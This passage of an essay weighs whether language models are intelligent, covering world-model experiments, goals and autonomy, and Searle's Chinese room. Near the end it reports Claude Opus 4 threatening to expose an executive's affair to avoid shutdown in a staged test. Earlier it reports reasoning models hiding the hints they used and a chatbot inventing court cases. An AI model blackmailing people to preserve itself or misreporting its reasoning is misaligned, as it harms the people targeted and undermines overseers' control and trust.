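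This procedure isn't haphazard, and a table of how often each word follows another could not carry it out. But Bender could fairly reply that the length of a line is a matter of form. The study shows that a model can calculate something that appears nowhere in its input, not that the model represents anything outside the text.

### A board that the model never saw

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model received only the names of squares, such as "E3", with no rules and no indication that there was a board. After training, its top choice was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version still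 almost always chose legal moves in those games, so it can't have been repeating stored games.

Li and colleagues could read the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. When they altered the numbers for a square, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the representation was simpler than it had first seemed. Ma and Rui note that it is linear and that researchers can change it directly. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white.

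Later work has questioned how much of a world model this is. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reports that the model works out the board from many separate local rules, each covering a particular pattern of moves, rather than from one general rule for flipping discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues further trained a similar model to draw the board. It often got squares wrong, but its incorrect boards tended to allow the same next moves as the correct ones. The model seemed to have learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict a legal move.

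Both sides can be right. The model has an internal representation of the board, and its choice of moves depends on that representation, so the response is mediated. But the representation is patchier than a player's idea of a board. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, while a text always leaves something about the world it describes undetermined.

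### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It became extremely good at predicting where a planet would go next. Newton explained such paths with a law for the force between two bodies,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the model had found this law, or something equivalent, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the forces as well.

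The model predicted them badly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers and got a complicated expression that made no physical sense. A different sample of solar systems gave a different expression. The model had apparently learned ways to extend the curves it was given, which worked for orbits but little else.

This result is strong evidence against a common defence of language models, that accurate prediction requires a model of whatever causes the data. It sometimes does, but here a system predicted very well without one. The result is weaker evidence that such a system isn't intelligent. Kepler was certainly intelligent, and he described the planets' orbits accurately more than seventy years before Newton published his law of gravitation. But Kepler had one compact description that holds for every planet, which the transformer seems to lack.

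The experiment shows that researchers should test separately whether a model has learned Newton's law, however good its predictions are. The transformer was trained only on orbits, whereas a chatbot can state the law because its training text does. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a chatbot would do with the same problem.

### When a likely answer beats the right one

A system that relied on how words usually combine would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for this effect in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, so the likelihood of the message shouldn't matter. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but 13%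 when it was an unlikely one.

The following year they repeated the tests with a preview of OpenAI's o1, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning before it reached an unlikely answer.

People make a similar mistake when they proofread and see the word they expected instead of the one on the page. A person decoding a cipher might also guess the end of a familiar sentence. But someone who knows the method and has enough time to work letter by letter would do about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar messages.

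Irrelevant details can also mislead a model. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. In school exercises, though, a number after "but" usually affects the answer, and a model that subtracts the 5 gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details added.

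The essay also describes how GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training cutoff and much worse on later ones. Its training data probably included some of the earlier problems, or close copies of them. These experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, so their exact figures shouldn't be applied to newer ones. According to the essay, though, such puzzling failures have persisted as models have improved.

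The parrot charge correctly predicts that the models would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely sentence. But it doesn't predict that GPT-4 would decode 13% of the unlikely messages correctly, since a model that only produced likely text would have got almost none of them right. The models seem to have had both a method for decoding the cipher and a strong tendency to produce familiar sentences, which could override the method.

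### What training on reasoning changed

The Chinese company DeepSeek described in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) how reinforcement learning changed a model's written reasoning. The company took a model trained to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model's average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so.

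Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the ones with the extra training. A model with a 3% chance of solving a problem on each try will succeed at least once in 100 tries about 95% of the time, so it has the ability, but not reliably. On this view, training mostly makes a model choose good lines of reasoning that it could already produce. That is still a large change, just as a student who used to find the right approach once in thirty attempts and now finds it every time has become better at mathematics.

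Written reasoning also shows some of what happens between prompt and answer, though not always accurately. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates that the sum is about 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together these give 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

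*What's the Plan?* mentions a more misleading mismatch between how a model reaches an answer and how it explains it. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an argument that leads to that answer. Newer reasoning models do this too. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints that researchers had put in the questions, it mentioned them in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

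People also give false accounts of their own thinking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most chose a pair on the right, and none mentioned its position as a reason. A system that gives misleading explanations may therefore still reason. The rationalised answers are in fact evidence of mediation, since the model must have been tending towards the answer before it wrote the argument.

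### Are the new proofs only recombination?

Solutions to unsolved problems are useful evidence because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open mathematical problems, and early in 2026 AI systems began to solve some of them. GPT-5.2 produced an argument for problem 728, and Harmonic's Aristotle system translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. As far as he knew, the result was new, though people had proved similar ones by similar methods.

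Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the proven statement is the one Erdős intended. The original wording of problem 728 was ambiguous, so mathematicians had to reconstruct the intended question. They also had to search the literature for earlier solutions.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think such proofs are evidence of general intelligence. They cite Tao's view that the results mainly reflect an ability to quickly search existing techniques and recombine them. They add that some Erdős problems remained open because few people had tried them, not because they were deep. They wrote soon after the first of these proofs appeared, so their judgement may not apply to later results.

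Whether recombination counts as intelligence depends largely on what the system recombines. Bender and colleagues meant combining words according to how often they occur together. A proof that combines known techniques must satisfy the conditions of each, and a single false step makes it invalid, however plausible it sounds. Most mathematicians also build new proofs mainly from existing techniques, so a rule that didn't count this kind of recombination as intelligent would exclude most of them too.

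A better objection is that a system could be wrong nearly all the time and still find a few proofs, if it made enough attempts and a program threw out the failures. The number of successes therefore means little without the number of attempts. But some problems have so many possible lines of proof that random attempts would almost never succeed, so a system that solves one must have had some way to tell which lines were promising.

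### Is a language model's response unmediated?

Claude's answer about Dallas depended on an inference about Texas, and the couplet about the rabbit depended on a planned word, so neither was "unmediated". The inference and the planning both happened during ordinary next-token prediction, without any written reasoning. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it can use the written steps to make much longer inferences, though those steps don't always reveal how it reached its conclusion.

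The description fits better when a model recites a poem or follows a familiar pattern into a wrong answer, as with the small kiwis. It may also fit much of what smaller models do, since the smallest versions of Qwen never chose "an". With the Dallas prompt, a model combined a shortcut and an inference in a single pass. People show a similar mixture. In the two-step task, the same volunteers partly repeated whatever had just been rewarded and partly used a model of the game.

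A critic can respond that the features for Texas are themselves products of statistics. That is true, but it is a different objection. The original objection was that nothing of the right kind happens between the prompt and the word, and the experiments found something there that changed the word when it was altered. The critic now has to explain what is wrong with a plan or an inference that a network learned from text.

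## Must an intelligent system have goals and act unprompted?

A language model can plan a rhyme or infer which state a city is in, but it does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it doesn't seem to want anything. Many people see this as the main difference between a chatbot and a person.

The complaint combines three separate requirements: starting to act without a prompt, having goals, and choosing those goals for oneself. A system can meet one but not another. An alarm clock starts ringing by itself but has no goals. A taxi driver has a goal on every trip, but the passenger chooses it.

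| System | Starts unprompted | Has goals | Chooses its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaGo | Depends on set-up | To win the game | No |
| Chatbot | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Program that wakes a language model every hour to sort email | Yes, by a timer | Yes, set by the user | Mostly only the steps along the way |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Partly |

### An oracle that answers only when asked

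Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't set their own goals or act unprompted, but they deny that intelligence requires either. In a passage reproduced at Daily Nous, they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, and argue that such a system would be intelligent. They suggest that we confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both. Johnson reports that they see AI's growing autonomy as a reason for careful design and shared governance, but don't think it adds to AI's intelligence.

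Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, finds this reply much too quick. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. If so, he says, language models are not generally intelligent and never could be. He thinks Chen and colleagues have hardly argued against this condition, though he doesn't claim to know that it is correct.

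An oracle, a system that acts only to answer questions, is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence by itself requires starting unprompted. If a mathematician fell into a dreamless sleep whenever nobody was asking her a question, her proofs would still take as much intelligence as anyone else's.

The oracle example is a weaker reply to Conner because it leaves out how the oracle finds its answers. An oracle that used Block's lookup table would strike most people as unintelligent, but one that worked out its answers would have to do much of what Conner requires. To prove a difficult theorem, it might try to prove a smaller result first, notice that this wasn't working, and try a different one. Those are new goals, pursued adaptively, even though they all help answer somebody else's question. A good oracle could therefore meet Conner's condition without speaking unprompted. His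 claim that language models could never meet it needs a further argument that they can't form or pursue goals at all.

Chen and colleagues define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can, and this definition also causes them a problem. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that a disembodied alien without motor control might be intelligent and still not meet it. One could say something similar about initiative. A doctor on a bus may notice a worrying mole on a stranger's neck, and noticing that something needs doing is a cognitive task. An oracle that hears only about the stranger's knee will not mention the mole. But it might if someone asked what else they should worry about, so it may have the ability and lack only the occasion to use it.

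### Is predicting text a goal?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence" in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview. He likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton says that something without goals is only a "behaving system".

Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that a goal has to be about changing the world, and that predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes next. He also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward, so a system can try something and find out whether it worked. A model trained on text learns what a person said in a given situation, but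 not what would happen if it said the same thing.

Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if you ask it to. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised if the user says something else, meaning that it won't adjust. He is right about the model's weights, but an unexpected reply still affects what the model writes afterwards.

Patel made a better objection based on reinforcement learning. A model had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton granted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said that mathematics is a special case, closer to ordinary planning, whereas a system can learn what its actions do in the physical world only from experience. This is a large concession, because companies now train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning.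 The rest of Sutton's argument is mainly about how machines should learn.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that learning by imitation is itself reinforcement learning, with episodes that are one token long. There is some mathematical support for this. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, and the reward is 1 for choosing that token and 0 for any other. The expected reward is then *p*, while ordinary training tries to raise ln *p*. Since

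∇*p* = *p* × ∇ln *p*,

both methods push the weights in the same direction on any one example, but the reward method pushes only *p* times as hard. If *p* is 0.01, its push is a hundredth as strong. Still, the comparison doesn't answer Sutton's main point, because the rest of the training text stays the same whatever the model guesses.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton thinks animals learn by prediction and trial and error, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such copying a small addition to what people share with other animals. If Henrich is right, much of human ability comes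 from copying others, so learning by imitation doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence.

Alexander's comparison with evolution suggests that the purpose of a model's training need not be the model's own goal. Changing the circumstances is a better way to find out what goals a model has, if any. William James (1890) noted that if you put a card between a magnet and iron filings, the filings just press against the card, whereas Romeo finds a way round or over a wall to reach Juliet. The experiments on rats and food pellets tested whether the animal stopped working for an outcome that had lost its value.

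AlphaGo passes a limited version of this test. When it was well ahead, it often gave up points it could have kept, because it was maximising its chance of winning rather than its margin. A user could test a language model by asking it to book a train to a concert and then mentioning that the concert has been cancelled. If the model asks whether the user still wants the ticket, it is responding to what the ticket was for, even though nobody told it to stop booking.

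McCarthy's definition may also fit the oracle better than Sutton suggests. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes a reply that the goals don't have to belong to the intelligent system, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. The same page mentions that bacteria seek food and avoid hazards, so having goals can't be enough for intelligence either. It also includes the argument that a system that only reduces its prediction errors can still learn powerful abstractions, because it has to compress its data.

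Sutton doesn't always treat the matter as all or nothing. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Triggering a response and deciding on one

In *Zombies and Consciousness* (2005), the philosopher Robert Kirk distinguishes systems in which a stimulus merely triggers a response from systems that decide what to do. He starts with what he calls a pure reflex system, whose whole behaviour could be listed as stimuli and their fixed responses. For example, when a fly's feet lose contact with a surface, its wings start to buzz.

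Reflexes can look clever. A female cricket can pick out one male's song among several nearly identical ones and get around obstacles to reach him. Kirk reports a simple explanation, in which one device in her body resonates only to that song and another makes the legs farther from the song work harder, which turns her towards it.

More flexible systems have reflexes that can be switched on and off. Kirk imagines a lizard that normally approaches lettuce, but when it sees a hawk, its feeding reflexes turn off and another set turns on that sends it running for cover. A dragonfly may go further and learn which perch should set off its perching reflexes. These creatures have internal state, but Kirk thinks they still don't control their own behaviour, because a response simply follows once something triggers it.

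What they lack is the ability to monitor a response and change it. If a dragonfly always escapes in the same zigzag, birds can learn to anticipate it. A dragonfly that noticed the bird still behind it and changed course would have a better chance. Kirk calls a system a decider if it can do the following:

- initiate and control its behaviour using what it knows
- acquire and retain information about its surroundings
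- interpret that information
- assess its situation
- choose between courses of action
- have goals

A bird is about to eat a strawberry when it sees two eyes in some fur. If it then weighs the berry against the danger from the cat, it is a decider. It doesn't need language or a sophisticated concept of cats.

In Kirk's theory of consciousness, a decider with one further feature must have experiences. The reviewer of *Zombies and Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remains unconvinced that any set of functions must give rise to experience. The distinction between triggering and deciding doesn't depend on that claim, because Kirk defines deciders without assuming that they are conscious. He also connects the distinction with intelligence. He thinks most people won't call something really intelligent unless it works out its own behaviour from its own assessment of the situation,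 although he admits that he hasn't asked many of them.

Within a game of Go, AlphaGo comes close to meeting Kirk's conditions. It interprets the position, estimates who is winning, compares moves and considers the opponent's replies. Outside the game it has nothing to decide. It even resigned by a rule its engineers had written, which applied when it estimated its chance of winning at below about 10%.

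Kirk's pure reflex systems exclude any system in which the output of one reflex serves as the input to another. He says these are potentially as powerful as programmed computers. Even on its own, the policy network passes numbers from layer to layer in this way, as neural networks do. So you can't call it a pure reflex system merely because each step is simple, or because you could in principle list every position with its response.

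A chatbot also interprets its input and keeps track of what the user has said. It is less clear that it monitors the effects of its actions. It can read its own earlier words and the user's reply, but if it recommends a recipe, it usually doesn't find out how the dinner turned out. A model that runs some code, reads the error message and rewrites the code fits Kirk's description much better.

### Is human speech free of its stimulus?

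In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that asks what you want if you touch it in one place and cries out in pain if you touch it in another. He thought speech would always distinguish a machine from a person, because no machine could arrange its words to suit the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even very dull people can. As Kirk explains, Descartes also thought a machine couldn't behave appropriately in an arbitrary variety of situations.

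Chomsky revived the argument in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), under the name "the creative aspect of language use". He claimed that people can produce an unlimited number of new sentences, and that what they say suits the situation even though no stimulus determines it. The combination matters because random speech would also be independent of stimuli but wouldn't make sense. Carchidi thinks that science can describe this ability but not explain it.

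It is hard to see how a test could distinguish free action from a complex response to a complex stimulus. Two visitors to a gallery may say different things about the same painting, but they have different memories and moods, so the painting and their internal states together could still determine what they say. To rule this out, a tester would have to show one visitor the painting twice in exactly the same internal state and get two different remarks, which nobody can do.

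If researchers turn off a language model's randomness and give it the same text, it produces the same output, apart from occasional differences caused by the hardware. We therefore know that the model's output is a function of its input and weights, but we can't check whether something similar is true of people. This difference in what we can find out isn't evidence that people are free in a way that models aren't.

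With randomness on, a model can give different suitable answers to the same prompt. If it has two equally good words at each of 20 points in a paragraph, it can write 2²⁰, or about a million, versions. Judged by its output alone, it then seems to have all the features that Chomsky listed. He could fairly reply that choosing at random among good answers is not freedom, but then a listener cannot detect the freedom he has in mind from what a speaker says.

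A listener could still notice that people can ignore a question, change the subject or speak up when nobody has addressed them, while a chatbot nearly always answers. However, companies train chatbots to be helpful, so this difference may reflect what developers want more than what a language model can do.

Recent authors disagree about how much language models have changed the argument. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (2024), Carchidi argues that nobody has shown that these models reproduce the creative use of language, and that treating them as theories of human language overlooks this creativity. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), Chai and Railton are more impressed by the models, noting that large ones can write fluent text in response to an open-ended range of requests, to a degree that earlier programs with hand-written rules never managed. Many theorists in the 1960s thought that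 only inborn, rule-governed structures could explain this ability in people. Chai and Railton add that models learn language very differently from people.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes nearly the opposite view to Chomsky's. In *General Reactivity Theory*, he suggests that the whole mind is a stimulus-response system, provided that stimuli and responses can be psychological, as when one thought is a response to another. This avoids the crudeness of behaviourism, but it is still open to Chomsky's complaint that Skinner could name the stimulus only after hearing the response.

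### Models that prompt themselves

A simple program can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts for hours after one instruction, such as to find out why a website is slow and fix it.

1. The software sends the model the instruction, with a list of tools it can use, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. The model writes a command.
3. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text.
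4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next command.
5. The software repeats the last two steps until the model writes that it has finished, or until the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

If a job takes 400 rounds, the user supplies the first input, and the other 399 are the results of the model's own actions. Sutton's remark that a model doesn't influence the tokens it receives is therefore not true here. If the model deletes a file, its next input will be different because the file is gone. The model can also set itself smaller goals that the user never mentioned, such as measuring how long each page takes to load.

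The user still starts the agent, but a programmer can easily change that by adding a timer that runs the model every hour to check whether anything needs doing. The whole system then starts work without a prompt from any person. It would be strange if a few lines of code could make an unintelligent system intelligent, so starting unprompted can't be what separates the two. Hunger and the body's daily clock prompt people in much the same way as the timer prompts the model, and nobody chose to have either, so the objection that the initiative comes from the timer and not from the model would also apply to people.

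In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google as agents in a continuous loop, without giving them a task and with a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next. In 18 runs, the agents either carried out projects over many cycles, investigated their own thinking, or wrote about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run.

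The agents were still responding to stimuli, because the software kept calling them and the text describing their situation was an input. But all the models were in the same kind of loop, so the loop doesn't explain why one model started a project while another wrote philosophy. As with the flies in the white drum, the explanation has to include something inside the system, in this case probably a tendency left by training.

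Anthropic reported a related result in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked to each other with hardly any instructions, 90% to 100% of the conversations turned to consciousness, and many went on to thanks and spiritual remarks. The same drift occurred in about 13% of longer test conversations in which the model had a task or role. Nobody had asked for this, but it isn't much evidence of a goal, because a system without goals can also reach the same end from many starting points, as water does when it runs into a valley. The conversations also didn't test whether the model would work around an obstacle to reach the subject.

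One commenter at Daily Nous asked whether models that had tried to blackmail their users weren't plausible cases of agency. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Another commenter replied to the first that he knew of no such experiments, and that a chatbot that writes "Free me!" is only producing text of a familiar kind.

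The model picked out one fact from a pile of emails and used it to try to stay in operation. A system with that goal would do the same, even if the behaviour may have arisen, as the sceptical commenter could say, because the model was continuing a familiar story about a machine that resists being switched off. However, the experimenters had left it few other options, and in some versions they had given it a goal that a shutdown would have defeated. In 2026, agents outside such staged scenarios also pursued aims that nobody had set them.

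### Does it matter who sets the goal?

Chai and Railton treat agency as several capacities that come in degrees, and list goal-directedness separately from autonomy. A light switch with a motion sensor has hardly any agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts up when the floor is dusty has a little more. Today's AI agents can plan and form sub-goals, but people mostly set their final goals, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go.

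Chai and Railton think that this dependence on people isn't essential to agency, since humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans. They add that such freedom might help a system become more intelligent, because the more of its behaviour someone fixes in advance, the less it can adapt, explore and learn from the results. Their example is AlphaZero, which improved when its developers removed the human games and let it learn from its own play. But its developers still decided that it should try to win, so the example supports freedom in how to pursue a goal more than freedom to choose one.

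Nobody can choose all their goals, because choosing a goal for a reason requires already caring about something. People didn't choose to dislike pain or to enjoy company, for example. If intelligent systems had to choose their most basic goals, people wouldn't qualify either, even if human behaviour were nothing like stimulus and response.

It would be more reasonable to require that a system can revise its goals when it learns something new. People do this all the time, though they can also be highly intelligent while working on a problem someone else chose, as the mathematicians who broke German ciphers in the Second World War were. Language models can also drop or change a goal during a task when new information makes it pointless, but they do this unreliably, and developers often have good reason to limit how much they can do it. AlphaGo can't do it at all, and would keep playing to win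 even if the match organisers announced that the prize would go to the loser.

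## Does responding correctly amount to understanding?

A system could pursue goals, plan ahead and answer every question correctly without understanding what the questions were about. Block's lookup table seems unintelligent because its processing is too simple, but according to this objection, a system could have processing of any complexity and still not grasp what its symbols mean.

### A man who follows rules for Chinese

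Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the best-known argument that responding correctly does not amount to understanding. He discussed a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could still answer that he didn't, because it contained general information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories.

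Searle tested the claim that running a program is enough for understanding by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to send back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call some of the sheets "stories" and others "questions", and they call what he sends back "answers", but he doesn't know this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that he has everything the computer has and still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

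The argument covers programs in general, including language models, although their rules would look very different. To produce one token with GPT-3, Searle would have to do roughly two steps of arithmetic for each of its 175 billion weights, which would take him about 11,000 years at one step per second. Intuitions about what such a process could or couldn't understand are hard to trust. Searle could reply, correctly, that doing the same arithmetic faster wouldn't teach him any Chinese, but his critics don't claim that he would be the one who understood it.

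### Does the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and it is this system that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

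The man in Searle's Chinese room could be running a process that understands Chinese, even though he can't say in English what any of the symbols mean. Similarly, a laptop can run software that imitates an old games console and loads games that the laptop's own operating system can't open. Searle considered a version of this idea, in which the man has one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more.

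Searle has a better point when he says that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think the system understands. Its defenders rely on the correct answers, but he devised the example to show that correct answers aren't enough. He adds that if processing information were enough, his stomach would understand something too. Experiments on language models partly answer this. Researchers have found internal patterns that stand for things such as Texas, and changing them changes the answers in the appropriate way, whereas nobody has found anything similar in a stomach. Searle would probably say that the patterns stand for Texas only because the researchers interpret them that way.

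The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who says this has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know that and is still only matching shapes.

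### An octopus on a telegraph cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller also argued, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that connections with the world matter for understanding. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it becomes very good at predicting what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

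In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus learns the patterns in messages between two people on separate islands, then impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

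The question about the bear is no longer a good test. When Bender and Koller tried it on GPT-2, the replies were useless, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas chatbots trained on an enormous amount of text, including a lot about bears. Bender and Koller can still say that a chatbot passes on other people's advice without understanding it, but if so, the octopus's poor advice wasn't what showed that it didn't understand.

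Text also contains a surprising amount of information about the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models trained on text represent colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive the colours. People blind from birth also learn from conversation which colours are similar. They don't know what it is like to see red, but they at least partly understand the word.

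Many newer models learn from more than text. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning if its training data included more than form, so their argument doesn't rule out understanding in a model that also trains on photographs. In 2023, Google DeepMind trained a model called RT-2 on web text, images and recordings of a robot at work. RT-2 controls a robot arm by generating movements as strings of numbers, just as it generates words. When someone asked for an object that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock.

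RT-2 is close to Searle's imaginary robot, because its camera images and arm movements are numbers that a program handles by rule. Searle would say it understands nothing. His critics would say the robot as a whole connects the word "rock" with rocks, regardless of what a man doing its arithmetic would know.

### Is it enough to answer "what if" questions?

Chen and colleagues set a lower standard in a passage that the philosopher Ali Hasan quotes at Daily Nous. They are responding to critics who say language models lack the representations of the physical world that real understanding requires. They say having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different, which means answering counterfactual questions. One such question is whether Schank's customer would have paid if his hamburger had been properly cooked.

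Hasan objects that this standard conflicts with Searle's argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. The man in the room would send back the right answer to the question about the hamburger, so the room would have a world model by this standard, even if nothing in it understood the story. Block's machine would pass too, because its list includes sensible replies to "what if" questions.

Chen and colleagues could reply that correct answers to counterfactual questions are evidence of a world model, not what having one consists in. This would be better than distinguishing a world model from understanding, which wouldn't answer the critics' complaint about a lack of understanding. Correct answers are quite good evidence because counterfactual questions are often harder than ordinary prediction. The transformer that predicted planets' orbits hadn't learned a sensible law of gravity, so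 it might well have failed if asked where a planet would go if its sun were twice as heavy.

They also deny that intelligence requires a body. One of their examples is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner replies that Hawking always had a body, and that people who insist on a body often mean adaptive feedback from the environment. Hawking had also learned to talk, walk and handle objects long before he became ill. His case shows that someone can remain intelligent with very little movement, but not that a system could come to understand the world without ever acting in it.

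### What follows from "That's red"?

A parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red, and only then, may detect red things as reliably as a person does. Iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, by rusting when it gets wet, but nobody thinks it has the concept of water. The philosopher Robert Brandom, developing ideas from Wilfrid Sellars, argues that the parrot lacks the concept of red. For Brandom, having a concept means being able to make inferences with it, and the parrot can't infer that a scarlet thing is red, that a red thing is coloured, or that something red all over isn't also green.

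This gives a useful meaning to the complaint that a system only reacts. The parrot only reacts, in the sense that it can't use "That's red" as a reason for anything or take anything else as a reason against it. Unlike Searle's objection, this complaint can be tested by asking the system questions.

Language models do well by this standard. A model trained only on text is nearly the opposite of the parrot, since it has never seen anything red but can state what follows from something's being red and what rules that out. Rapaport would call this syntax, because he uses that word for all the relations among a system's own symbols and "semantics" for the relations between symbols and the world. The difference matters because the more probable phrase isn't necessarily the true one. In an example he borrows, you may be more likely to read "pigs fly" than "pigs walk".

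Sellars and Brandom think that fully mastering a word like "red" requires being able to draw inferences with it and to apply it to red things. A model that can identify the red car in a photograph and explain why it isn't green seems to have both abilities.

### Can a language model answer for what it says?

Brandom thinks that making a claim also involves a commitment, which entitles other people to ask the speaker for reasons and to expect the speaker to withdraw the claim if the reasons are bad. A chatbot can do some of this. It usually gives reasons when asked and often corrects itself when someone points out a mistake, but it sometimes gives up a true claim because the user objects.

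In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it said yes. The lawyers were held responsible for the false claim because a chatbot can't be. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that a model that passes the bar exam doesn't even behave as if it knows the law, because knowing the law in practice includes valuing truth. He says people learn to trust one another partly by examining the thinking behind each other's decisions.

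A commenter at Daily Nous adds that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a language model's mistakes are completely unpredictable. The claim about language models is exaggerated, since Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models could often estimate fairly well how likely their answers were to be right, at least when the questions were suitably formatted.

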